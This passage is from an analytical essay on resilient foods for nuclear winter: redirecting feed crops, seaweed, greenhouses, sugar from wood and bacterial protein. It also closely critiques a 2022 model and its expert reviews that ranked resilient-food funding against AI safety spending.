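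The next step is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, report that animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuel and other uses take 9%. Chickens eat about 8 calories for every calorie of food they provide, and cattle more than 30. In a normal year, using all of these crops as human food would increase the calories available by about 70%, enough for roughly 4 billion more people. The gain would be much smaller in a nuclear winter, because most of the feed crops would fail too.

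Redirecting crops from biofuel and animal feed to people is cheap but could be slow. Rivers and colleagues expect high prices to end the use of food crops for biofuel after about six months and for animal feed after about twelve. Governments could act sooner by immediately stopping the breeding of most livestock, although slaughterhouses could work only about 10% faster. Keeping dairy cows on grass and straw would make sense, since a kilogram of feed that people can't eat yields about 400 kcal of milk but only 22 kcal of beef.

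US law currently requires fuel companies to use fixed volumes of biofuel, however bad the harvest. The maize that went into American ethanol in 2022 had enough calories for 600 million people. García Martínez and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement automatically when food prices are very high.

Argentina grows enough calories for about 600 million people, or 13 times its population. In the most severe nuclear winter, it could not feed its own people if its meat and biofuel industries kept using food crops as usual. If they stopped, it could feed almost four times its population.

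### Crops, greenhouses and seaweed

Parts of the tropics would probably stay frost-free during the growing season even in the most severe case. Farmers there could replace some of their usual crops with potatoes and rapeseed, which tolerate cool weather, or with wheat, barley and sugar beet, which can survive frost. In the model, harvests increase after ten months, because farmers need two months to prepare for planting and the crops take eight months to grow.

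Rivers and colleagues describe the improvement with a simple formula. If *f* is the share of normal production that a country would still have without new crops, the share with them is

*f*^0.8

If *f* is 11%, the result is 17%, an increase of about half. If nothing would grow, *f* is zero and new crops don't help. The formula is only a shortcut, because Rivers and colleagues chose the exponent to match the average result of a single crop-model run and then applied the same exponent to every country.

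A shortage of seed potatoes could seriously limit the plan. It raises potatoes' share of the world's cropland from 1.7% to 14%, so farmers would need about eight times as many seed potatoes, and would have to plant potatoes that hungry people wanted to eat. Many farmers would be growing the crop for the first time. The model also assumes that fertilizer production continues, which would require a working chemical industry.

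Simple greenhouses, made from plastic sheets on wooden frames, would trap some warmth. Rivers and colleagues expect them to reduce the cooling in the tropics from 12.5°C to 9°C and raise yields there by 44%. The researchers assume that construction starts after two months and that greenhouses eventually cover 190 million hectares, almost 150 times the area of about 1.3 million hectares they covered in 2019. Factories might not be able to make enough plastic film, and the film would block some of the little light that remained. Greenhouse crops would also cost more than crops grown outdoors.

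Seaweed grows on ropes in the sea and tolerates cold water and weak light. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs in less than a year. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of anyone's diet, because it contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. Even with that limit, new farms would use about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, while the world made about 220 tonnes a day in 2016. Workers would also have to dry the seaweed in cold, damp weather.

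The price looks reasonable if these problems can be solved. According to an estimate in García Martínez and colleagues' review, 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year, at up to $0.50 per kilogram, would meet about 10% of human calorie needs. One person's daily calories would therefore take about 0.9 kg of seaweed and cost up to about 45 cents.

Mushrooms need no sunlight, but they are mostly water, and the 2021 world harvest supplied about 0.2% of global calorie needs. Growing them takes a lot of labour and energy per calorie, so they would be more useful as a source of vitamin D than as a staple.

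### Food from wood, gas and electricity

Wood and straw contain cellulose, long chains of sugar molecules that people can't digest. Factories can break the chains into edible sugar. Paper mills already have much of the equipment for processing wood, so converting them would be faster than building new plants. In the model, companies start after two months and eventually convert two-thirds of the world's paper mills. The sugar would provide energy but no protein.

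Some bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. They can be grown in large tanks and dried into a protein-rich powder. The powder costs more per calorie than sugar, but a day's protein for one person would cost only 15 to 25 cents. The factories are expensive and slow to build. Rivers and colleagues assume that construction stops after 33 months, because factories built later would have too few years of high demand to justify the investment.

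Other bacteria feed on hydrogen, which electricity can produce from water. This process turns a little over 10% of the electricity into food calories, compared with about 2% for algae grown under lamps. At 10%, one person's food would take about 24 kilowatt-hours a day. Feeding a billion people this way would take the continuous output of about a thousand large power stations, so these bacteria could probably supply only part of the diet. Rivers and colleagues leave them out of their model.

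| Food | Start-up time in the model | Cost of a day's calories | Possible share of world calorie needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated crops | 10 months to larger harvests | Mainly seed, fertilizer and training | About 17% |
| Greenhouse crops | 2 months before building starts | More than outdoor crops | About 30% after the first year |
| Seaweed | 1 month before building starts | About $0.45 | 10%, because of dietary limits |
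| Sugar from plant fibre | 2 months before conversion starts | $0.43–0.91 | 100%, using all the world's harvested wood and crop waste |
| Protein from methane | 2 months before building starts | $1.65–2.81 | Nearly 300%, using all the world's natural gas |

The shares for sugar and methane protein are the most that the raw materials would allow. Actual production would be far smaller because people also need wood and gas for other things and factories take time to build.

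### A calorie budget for the worst case

Rivers and colleagues combine these measures in a month-by-month model of the first ten years after 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. The model spreads food over time so that as much as possible is available in the worst month. The result is the share of people who could receive 2,100 kcal a day in that month if everyone else received nothing.

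| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15% | |
| Less waste, and a delayed end to feed and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing | 37% | |
| People fed before animals and biofuel producers | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

If trade continues, cutting waste and gradually ending the use of crops for feed and fuel would supply an average of 1,092 kcal per person per day. Rationing and giving people priority would raise this to 1,449 kcal. Relocated crops, greenhouses, seaweed, sugar and methane protein would add another 840 kcal, bringing the total to 2,289 kcal, which is 189 more than people need.

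That margin is thin. If resilient food production were a quarter below plan, the world would be slightly short of food. If it were half of what was planned, resilient foods would supply 420 kcal and the total would be 89% of what people need, leaving about 850 million people with no food.

Trade and resilient foods help much more together than separately. Trade raises the share of people fed by 18 percentage points without resilient foods and by 41 with them. Without trade, a tropical country with a long coast might grow more seaweed than its people could eat while an inland country starved.

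In the model, Nigeria runs short of food within six months if trade stops, because its food reserves are small and its main harvest comes late in the year. Most resilient foods would arrive too late to prevent the first deaths.

Rivers and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on survival. The results leave out damage to factories, roads and power grids, the loss of trade in fertilizer and fuel, and continued fighting. The estimates for factory-made foods look especially optimistic, because the 150-million-tonne case assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and several European countries, which have much of the industry that would have to make the sugar and protein.

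### Trials and national plans

Most of the evidence still comes from models. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are growing crops in chambers that imitate nuclear winter conditions, but Jehn reported in February 2026 that the trials were unfinished. They will provide only a first data point, and Jehn would like small field trials next.

ALLFED released sixteen papers in 2025, according to *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*. Its work included studies of seaweed farming, ways of turning electricity into food, and the vulnerability of city water supplies. Jehn also cites two 2025 preprints. According to one, moving crops could substantially reduce the losses in a nuclear winter. People in low-income countries could still suffer malnutrition without trade and a great deal of aid, according to the other.

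Industrial trials would reduce the uncertainty more than another model would. García Martínez and colleagues want companies to convert a paper mill to sugar production and to build a pilot methane-protein plant with crews working around the clock. These trials would show how quickly companies could build in an emergency. They also suggest testing whether large numbers of farmers can switch to unfamiliar crops. Rivers and colleagues put the cost of the research and pilot plants at $30 million to $300 million. In modelling production, they assume that this work is done before the war.

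National planning has made less progress. Researchers have drafted detailed proposals for Argentina and New Zealand, and another author has called for preparations in Norway. The New Zealand proposals include stockpiling seeds and machine parts, planning fuel rationing, and agreeing with neighbouring countries on how to cooperate in a food crisis. These are all recommendations to governments. In March 2026, New Zealand officials could find no document about a nuclear winter plan.

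### If countries stop exporting food

Governments have often restricted food exports in much smaller crises, including the rice crisis of 2007–08, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the aftermath of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A few large exporters could set off a wave of bans. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues estimate in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (2025) that many countries would lose 50–100% of their food imports if something blocked the sun. Rivers and colleagues find that ending food trade would leave 6% of the world's calorie needs unmet even with normal harvests, rationing and no use of crops for feed or biofuel.

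Rivers and colleagues reply that some trade would probably survive. Australia and Argentina could still produce more than they need, and coastal countries would soon have seaweed to sell. A country might also send food early on in return for a promise of help later. Governments that expect to produce enough food at home have less reason to ban exports, so preparing resilient foods could protect trade.

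These incentives are sensible, but frightened governments may not follow them. Jehn, who is generally hopeful about the technology, says there are no clear ideas for how to keep trade and cooperation going after a nuclear war. International agreements made beforehand might help, though a government facing famine could break them.

Even without trade, resilient foods raise the share of people fed in the model from 51% to 68%, or about 1.3 billion more people. They still could not prevent a global famine, because almost 2.5 billion people would remain without food.

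### If conflict blocks distribution

Producing enough food does not guarantee that people receive it. Rivers and colleagues assume that food moves freely within each country, but armed groups could seize it and hungry crowds could attack warehouses. García Martínez and colleagues leave open whether some shocks would cause social order to break down no matter how well people had prepared.

During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from cash crops and livestock to staple crops, and favoured milk over meat. Britain introduced rationing and price controls, and the diets of its poorest people improved. But Britain also kept a functioning government and continued to import food. Countries outside a nuclear war might manage something similar, but it would be much harder for those under attack.

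Knowing that enough food was coming might reduce panic and hoarding, but nobody has tested this on anything like the necessary scale. A plan would also need rations or vouchers for people who could not afford food, because extra production alone would not help them.

### If the winter is milder than the models predict

Some of these measures would be unnecessary if the sceptics of nuclear winter are right. Robock's group calculates that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, everyone could be fed if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared it evenly worldwide. Producing sugar and bacterial protein on a large scale would matter mainly in a more severe winter, or if countries refused to share.

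Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 10% fall in world food production could kill 500 million people, mostly because poor people could not afford the higher prices. Several bad harvests at once, a new crop disease or a regional nuclear war could each cause a shortfall of that size. Rationing, emergency aid and flexible biofuel rules would help in each case.

Uncertainty about nuclear winter affects what to prepare first. Measures that stretch existing food are cheap and useful in any shortage, so governments can justify them without accepting the worst forecasts. The case for building many factories in advance depends much more on those forecasts. The case for pilot plants depends less on them, because pilot plants cost little and would show whether factories could be built quickly.

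### Could a food plan make war more acceptable?

Protection against a danger can make people more willing to risk it, a problem economists call moral hazard. A leader who expected the population to survive a nuclear winter might be slightly less afraid of starting a war, and voters might put less pressure on governments to disarm.

Denkenberger and colleagues allow for this by reducing the benefit of resilient food. In one version of their model, which draws partly on a survey of researchers, the reduction is 1–10% for a full-scale nuclear war. In another, with inputs from Sandberg, it is 0.1–1%. The ranges meet at 1%, which is a reasonable single figure, but both ranges are judgements, and nobody has measured the effect.

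Resilient food would plausibly have only a small effect on deterrence, because it would not protect anyone from explosions, fires or radiation. In the most severe case that Robock's group studied, these directly kill about 360 million people. The famine that followed would probably not deter a leader prepared to accept such losses.

It is also possible to work out how large the effect would have to be to make a food plan harmful. Suppose the plan prevents a share *m* of the long-term loss from a war but raises the chance of war by a fraction *r*. It still reduces the expected loss if

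(1 + *r*) × (1 − *m*) < 1, or *r* < *m* / (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 10%, the plan does more good than harm unless it raises the chance of war by more than about 11%, for example from 1% a year to 1.11%. If *m* is only 1%, that limit falls to about 1%. The calculation covers only humanity's long-term future, and both limits would be lower if it also counted the people killed directly in the additional wars.

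## The model comparing resilient food with AI safety spending

Among donors who care most about protecting humanity's future, resilient food's main competitor for funding is AI safety, the research meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the two in 2022. They concluded that a dollar for resilient food would probably do more good than a dollar for AI safety, even if donors had already spent almost $100 million on resilient food. They chose AI safety for the comparison because people who worked on existential risk usually ranked it first, so a cause that beat it might be the top priority.

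Three of the paper's four authors have ties to ALLFED, which would benefit if donors followed the advice. Two of the four have also published on AI safety.

### How the simulation works

One half of the model covers food and the other covers AI safety, and each estimates the share of humanity's future value that one dollar would save. The food half uses the quantities in the formula from the first section, but with a range for each instead of a single number. In one version, food preparations stay useful for 5 to 50 years, with a 5% chance that the true figure is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

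The model uses Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 32,000 runs, a computer picks a random value from every range and calculates what a dollar would achieve if spent on resilient food or on AI safety. The share of runs in which food does better is the confidence that food is the better use of a dollar. The ratio of food's average result to AI safety's is the second measure. The two measures can favor different causes, because a cause that does worse in most runs can still have the higher average if it does far better in a few.

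The food half of the model has two versions. Denkenberger supplied the inputs for the first, partly from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, of whom two were among the paper's authors and four were affiliated with ALLFED. For the questions in the survey, each run of the model uses one of the eight answers, picked at random. Sandberg, another of the authors, supplied the inputs for the second version. The AI half is the same in both.

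### What the model assumes about food

The table gives the average for each input, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year (*p*) | 0.6% (0.006–2%) | 0.5% (0.02–1.5%) |
| Years for which preparations stay useful (*T*) | 20 (5–50) | 75 (30–150) |
| Long-term loss from the war (*L*) | 42% (1–90%) | 7% (5–10%) |
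| Share of that loss prevented (*m*) | 30% (3–90%) | 20% (10–50%) |
| Cost (*C*) | $80 million ($26–190 million) | $40 million ($10–100 million) |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% (1–8%) | 0.9% (0.5–1.5%) |
| Long-term loss from the shortfall | 13% (0.03–40%) | 0.03% (0.001–0.1%) |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% (2–70%) | 30% (10–70%) |

The model's nuclear war figures are better than those in its first version, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which Denkenberger put online in 2018. That version took its range for the chance of nuclear war, which went up to 7% a year, from a study of how false alarms could start a war between Russia and the United States. A reader objected that 7% a year would mean a nuclear war about every 14 years, when there had been none for more than 70. The 2022 survey version starts from the same study but also takes into account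 the years without a nuclear war.

To do this, the modellers describe the yearly chance of war with a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its average is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

and each year without a war adds 1 to *b*. The range in the false-alarm study corresponds to *a* = 0.61 and *b* = 30.19, which gives an average of 2.0%. By 2022 the American warning procedures that the study examined had been in use for about 47 years without causing a war. That raises *b* to 77.19 and lowers the average to just under 0.8%. The model also assumes that the coming years pass quietly and lowers the chance a little more for each one, which brings the average over the whole period to about 0.6%.

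Sandberg's version starts at 0.7% in 2022. Denkenberger and colleagues attribute this to a neutral starting assumption and 77 years without nuclear war, but the simplest calculation of that kind (*a* and *b* both 1 at the start) gives 1/79, or 1.3%. Denkenberger explained most of the gap in replies to comments on the 2018 version. Sandberg had calculated about 1.4% this way and then lowered it to 0.7%, so the figure is partly a judgement. The modellers were cautious on this input, since neither version allows for a war involving China and the survey version also leaves out deliberate attacks.

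They were less cautious about the damage. The survey's average long-term loss from a nuclear war is six times Sandberg's. In 2018, seven of 31 researchers replied, and their average was 17%. By 2022 the average was 42%. One more reply could not have raised it that much, because the eighth person would have had to answer 217%. Either different people replied, some changed their minds, or the modellers processed the answers differently. The average mitigation share also rose, from 17% to 30%, so the product of the two averages was more than four times as high in 2022 as in 2018.

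The mitigation shares are hard to reconcile with Denkenberger's view of nuclear winter. In the 2018 comments, Denkenberger gave a full-scale nuclear war about a 20% chance of ruining nearly all crops where they now grow, or about 50% if the attackers aimed to kill as many people as possible. Resilient food would do much less good after a war with no winter. Suppose one war in five causes a winter, and food preparations prevent half of the long-term loss from those wars and none from the others. For the preparations to prevent 30% of the total loss from nuclear war, wars with a winter must cause 60% of that loss, so each must do six times as much lasting damage as a war without one. If half of all wars caused a winter, each would need to do only one and a half times as much, which is easier to believe.

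The two versions disagree most about smaller food crises. A "10% shortfall" means a loss of 3% to 30% of the world's food production. The survey's average estimate is that one such shortfall would destroy 13% of humanity's future, about 400 times Sandberg's figure. The survey's estimate looks far too high. The survey question gave the eruption behind the 1816 "year without a summer" as an example, and there is little sign that it reduced humanity's potential by that much. At a 3% chance per year, there would be about three such shortfalls a century, which together would destroy about a third of the future. The results of the survey version depend more on this estimate than on any other input.

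On average, respondents also credited ALLFED's work so far, which had cost less than $1 million, with preventing 4% of the long-term loss from a nuclear war. Sandberg's average was 0.4%. When a reader asked in 2018 how papers and workshops could have achieved so much, Denkenberger said the averages were "a little high" but suggested that governments might find the papers online during a crisis. That may well happen, but such a high average from a group half of whom were affiliated with ALLFED is a reason to be wary of the survey's other answers about what food preparations can achieve.

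### What it assumes about AI safety

The AI safety half of the model comes mostly from an unpublished model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which compared charities, and from work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

| Input | Average | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from all causes over 100 years | 16% | 2.3–38% |
| AI's share of that risk | 26% | 6.4–58% |
| Existential risk from AI, estimated directly | 8% | 0.8–20% |
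| Safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive | 500 | 90–1,000 |
| Share of AI catastrophes averted by doubling all the work | 3% | 0.1–10% |
| Researchers eventually gained for each one added now | 2.3 | 0.75–5 |
| Cost of one researcher's whole career | $6 million | $3–10 million |

The first three inputs give two estimates of the risk from AI. One multiplies the total risk by AI's share, and the other estimates AI's risk directly. The model gives the first estimate two-thirds of the weight:

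⅔ × (16% × 26%) + ⅓ × 8% ≈ 5.4%

Denkenberger and colleagues point out that their total of 16% agrees with Ord's. But Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, well over half of the total, while the model's figure for AI is only about half as high.

Some other choices in the model favour AI safety. It counts the benefit of 2.3 researchers for each one added now, but the cost of only one. It also includes AI risk over a century, while food preparations stay useful for 20 or 75 years on average.

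The model's AI inputs describe the field as it looked around 2021, when Denkenberger and colleagues gave GPT-3 as their example of AI becoming more general. They put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, citing a source from 2017. They expected the field to spend $3 billion in total, which is also what 500 researchers would cost at $6 million each. To support that figure, they said donors had already pledged over $1 billion to AI safety research. One of their sources for this is a news report about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which funded the whole company, not just its safety research. The model therefore compares resilient food with AI safety as it was then, and newer figures could change the result.

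### Doing the calculation by hand

With Sandberg's averages for nuclear war, the formula from the first section gives

0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.20 / 40,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

A dollar spent on food therefore saves a little over one ten-billionth of the future's value, which is within the published range for Sandberg's version (3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰). The chance of at least one war in 75 years is about 31%, rather than the 37.5% given by the shortcut *p* × *T*, and using it lowers the result to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding the 10% shortfalls raises the result by only about 1%.

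The survey averages give 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for nuclear war and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the shortfalls, or 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ together. About 60% of that total comes from the shortfalls, the input that is hardest to believe. The published range runs from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

For AI safety, the calculation starts with one researcher:

1. Doubling the work of 500 researchers averts 3% of AI catastrophes, so each added researcher averts 0.006% on average.
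2. The first of the added researchers achieves about 1.4 times the average, because later ones have less left to do. That makes 0.0084%.
3. Each researcher added now eventually brings the total gain to 2.3 researchers, which raises the share to about 0.019%.
4. The risk from AI is 5.4%, so this saves about 0.001% of the future's value.
5. Dividing by $6 million gives about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar.

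The published range for AI safety is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹. A hand calculation makes food about 75 times as good as AI safety with Sandberg's averages and about 280 times as good with the survey's. But the published ratios for the average dollar in the food programme are only 10 and 20.

The difference comes mainly from division. Multiplying averages gives the correct average when the inputs are independent. For example, the benefit of being prepared one year sooner is *p* × *L* × *m*. This comes to 0.007% of the future's value using Sandberg's averages and 0.19% using the survey's, with shortfalls included. These are close to the 0.008% and 0.2% that Denkenberger and colleagues report.

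Dividing by the average size of a field can understate each researcher's expected share of the work. Suppose the AI safety field is equally likely to have 100 or 900 researchers. Dividing by the average of 500 gives each researcher a 0.2% share. But each would do 1% of the work in the small field and 0.11% in the large one, which averages 0.56%, nearly three times as much.

The model's range for the size of the field makes this problem much worse because the modellers used a normal distribution (a bell curve). If 5% of a bell curve lies below 90 and 5% above 1,000, about 2% lies below zero, which is impossible for a number of researchers. Even if the modellers cut that part off, some runs would have a field of just a few people. Adding a researcher looks 100 times as valuable in a run with five researchers as in a run with 500.

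A few such runs can dominate the average for AI safety, and they appear to have done so in the published figures. If food in the survey version saves 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar and is only 20 times as good as AI safety, then AI safety must average about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is more than twice its 95th percentile. This distortion makes AI safety look better, so removing it would increase food's advantage. It also makes the ratios an unreliable measure of how large that advantage is. Denkenberger and colleagues trust their confidence figures more than the ratios, because a few extreme runs hardly affect the share of runs in which food does better.

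### The published results

The preprint's abstract gives 86% and 95% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient food does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. The journal version by Denkenberger and colleagues gives 84% and 93%, and the table uses those figures. All these comparisons are with AI safety after the field has spent $3 billion.

| Dollar spent on food | Survey version: ratio | Survey version: confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio | Sandberg's version: confidence |
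|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

Sandberg's version gives lower ratios than the survey version but higher confidence, because its ranges are narrower. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the value of food varies about thirtyfold in Sandberg's version and about a thousandfold in the survey version, so food ranks below AI safety in more of the survey version's runs.

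The rows differ so much because the model assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of total spending buys the same additional benefit. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

1 / total spent so far

After $1 million has been spent, the next dollar does 100 times as much good as it would after $100 million. Under this rule, going from $1 million to $2 million does 15% as much good as going from $1 million to $100 million. The top row also went out of date as soon as ALLFED spent more money, since after $10 million the next dollar would do a tenth as much good as after the first million.

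Denkenberger and colleagues call their result robust because they had to make three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, very pessimistic about food before AI safety came out ahead. But they tested only the next dollar, where food leads by 400 or 100 to 1, depending on the version. At the 100 millionth dollar, food leads by only 4 to 1 in Sandberg's version, and lowering the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.018%, the pessimistic value from their test, would alone reverse the result.

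The pessimistic values could also be too optimistic. NunoSempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put different inputs into the 2018 version and got about 50% confidence, instead of 95%, that the next dollar is better spent on resilient food than on AI safety. NunoSempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates but still thought the case for having an organisation work on the problem was relatively solid.

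None of these confidence figures accounts for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the difficulty of predicting the long-term future significantly reduces their overall confidence. ALLFED's web page for their paper includes this caution in the reprinted abstract, but the short summary above it omits the caution, gives a confidence of "at least 84%" and suggests that resilient food should be a top priority. The 84% comes from one version of the model at one level of spending, so "at least" is not justified.

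The paper also compares what each cause would cost per life saved in the present generation. AI safety would cost $16 to $12,000 per life, assuming an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. An earlier study put resilient food at $0.20 to $400 per life, counting only the 10% shortfalls. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes. The figures for food and AI safety still depend on how likely the catastrophes are and how well the measures would work.

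### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, had three people assess the paper. Taylor (2023) compiled their scores in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the paper an overall score of 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, who studies risk and expert judgement, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65. All three thought the question highly relevant to global priorities. Janzwood did not feel qualified to judge the methods, and disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague.

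Bates made the most detailed criticisms, beginning with the use of AI safety as the basis for comparison. A mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety. If both did harm, the model could still rank food higher for doing less. Bates would have compared each with doing nothing, and wanted evidence that the AI safety half of the model was consistent with the reasoning that had led donors to fund AI safety.

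In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) told the three evaluators that they could have used an estimate of what the last dollar spent by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy achieves as their yardstick, if it had been available in time. That estimate is $200 trillion per world saved, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the future per dollar. They put their own median for resilient food at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar and called it roughly 10,000 times better, although the two numbers differ by a factor of 40,000.

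This comparison gives some support to Bates's complaint. By the hand calculation, a dollar spent on AI safety in the model also does more than 300 times as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Either the grant-maker was far too pessimistic about what its money could do, or the model's estimates for both resilient food and AI safety are far too high. If both are too high by a similar factor, the ratio between them could still be about right, but nothing in the model shows that the factors are similar.

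Bates also doubted that the first dollars would be the most valuable. If the programme has to develop a food before anyone can use it, the whole benefit arrives with the last dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success, for example by showing which foods could feed the most people for the least money. That is a fair answer for research, planning and telling leaders what is possible, but it works less well for a pilot factory, which is little use half built. The ratios of 400 and 100 depend heavily on the assumption that the first dollars are the most valuable, while the ratios for the average dollar depend on it much less.

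#### Survey bias and the second version

Bates's objections to the survey are harder to answer. Eight responses are very few for a numerical survey, and the authors who took part knew what it was for and had a reason to want an interesting result. Some important inputs, including the cost, came from earlier work by two of the authors rather than from the survey. Bates suggested running the model again without the answers from the authors and others at ALLFED. This would have been easy, since each run picks one of the eight answers, but the reply to Bates reports no such test.

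Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents from ALLFED probably overestimated both the damage from a nuclear war and the benefits of resilient food, and that the wording of the questions may also have inflated the answers. Asking for the "reduction in potential" from a nuclear war, for example, assumes that there is one. They kept the survey because eight people's views would be more varied than the authors' alone.

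Bates questioned whether Sandberg's version was an independent check on the survey, calling it another survey with a single respondent, who was also a co-author and not an expert on agricultural research. Bates also suspected that Sandberg had seen the survey inputs first. Denkenberger and colleagues said that Sandberg had not, but acknowledged that people in such a small field may share starting assumptions. Sandberg's estimates of long-term loss are far below the survey's, which suggests some independence. But the two versions differ sixfold on a nuclear war and 400-fold on a food shortfall, so they don't confirm each other just because resilient food comes out ahead in both.

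Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, was less concerned about the paper's ties to ALLFED. Janzwood argued that people who know a subject well enough to analyse it in depth often have a stake in it, and noted that the paper had disclosed the conflict. This is a good reason not to dismiss the model, but disclosing the conflict does not correct the model's inputs.

#### Discounting, markets and cost

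The model applies no discount rate, so it values a benefit thousands of years from now as much as the same benefit today. Bates said most economics editors would reject a paper that looked so far ahead without testing other rates, and Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that this deserved further work. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. Discounting would reduce the value of both causes, so it probably affects whether either is worth funding more than it affects which is better.

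Another objection concerns the 10% shortfalls, when resilient food is supposed to help because ordinary food would become too expensive for poor people. Bates pointed out that resilient food would have to be cheaper than the ordinary food it replaced, and that whoever could produce it would make large profits. Companies might therefore develop it without donors' help. Denkenberger and colleagues argue in the paper that the firms now making protein and sugar by these methods aren't planning for global catastrophes. Both points can be true, since a firm may see no profit in preparing for a crisis that might never come, but the model assumes that all the progress on resilient food would be due to donors' money.

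Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, questioned the model's structure, which nobody had tested against alternatives. Hanea also asked whether the food and AI halves were independent. Denkenberger and colleagues had treated them as separate to keep the problem manageable, but agreed that they were not independent. A nuclear war could destroy the factories that make AI chips, and AI in military command systems could change the chance of a war.

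Bates's most damaging criticism was about cost. Bates called the idea that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war "prima facie absurd". Those numbers are a little higher than the survey version's averages of $80 million and 30%, but the objection applies to either pair. The programme pays for research, planning and pilots before the war, and its benefits also depend on factories, roads and governments that still work afterwards. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that people would spend less on resilient food in a catastrophe than on stored food alone. They also conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, without giving a new figure. If the same benefits cost ten times as much, the average dollar spent on resilient food would do only about twice as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey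 version, and about the same amount in Sandberg's.

Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient food based on this paper alone. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had never meant to suggest that. They wanted to attract new money to resilient food, and they argued in the paper for more spending on both causes.

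## How the value of resilience depends on recovery and on AI timelines

At the 100 millionth dollar, resilient food gained 4 times as much per dollar as AI safety in Sandberg's version of the 2022 model, and 6 times as much in the survey version. The model calculates the gain per dollar by multiplying factors together, so cutting any one of resilient food's factors to a quarter would erase its advantage in Sandberg's version. Two factors are especially open to dispute: the long-term loss *L*, which depends on whether survivors would rebuild by themselves, and the useful life *T*, which depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The model also leaves out the danger that people saved from a nuclear war would still face when advanced AI arrives.

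### When helping survivors matters most

Suppose that survivors of some catastrophe would rebuild with probability *s* if nobody had prepared, and with probability *s*′ if somebody had. If failing to rebuild means losing the whole future, then

*L* = 1 − *s*

*m* = (*s*′ − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

*L* × *m* = *s*′ − *s*

The product is the rise in the chance of recovery. If survivors almost always rebuild, *L* is small and there is little to gain. If nobody can survive, *s* and *s*′ are both zero, so *m* is zero even though *L* is 1. These are the limiting cases of what Beckstead calls underkill and overkill.

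The table shows what happens in between for a measure that doubles the odds of recovery, for example from 1:1 to 2:1.

| Chance of recovery without the measure | With it | *L* | *m* | *L* × *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 10% | 47% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 33% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 90% | 9% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 99% | 1% | 1.0% |

If a measure doubles the odds of recovery, it is worth over thirty times as much when the chance of recovery is 50% as when it is 99%. The doubling is only an assumption, and real measures may work better in some catastrophes than in others, but any measure must lose its value when recovery is almost certain or almost impossible without it.

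Sandberg's average for *L* after a nuclear war is 7%. All else equal, resilient food's 4-to-1 lead over AI safety disappears if *L* falls to 1.75%. (The paper's main text gives the lead as 3 to 1, which would put the break-even point at 2.3%.) Someone who thinks civilization would recover fully from 99 nuclear wars in 100 should therefore prefer AI safety at this level of spending.

The survey version is harder to overturn in this way, though for a poor reason. About 60% of its benefit comes from the 10% food shortfalls, so food would still lead by about 3.6 to 1 even if nuclear war did no lasting harm. With Sandberg's much lower estimate of the damage from shortfalls, food's lead in the survey version drops to about 2.4 to 1, and disappears if *L* for nuclear war is below about 18%.

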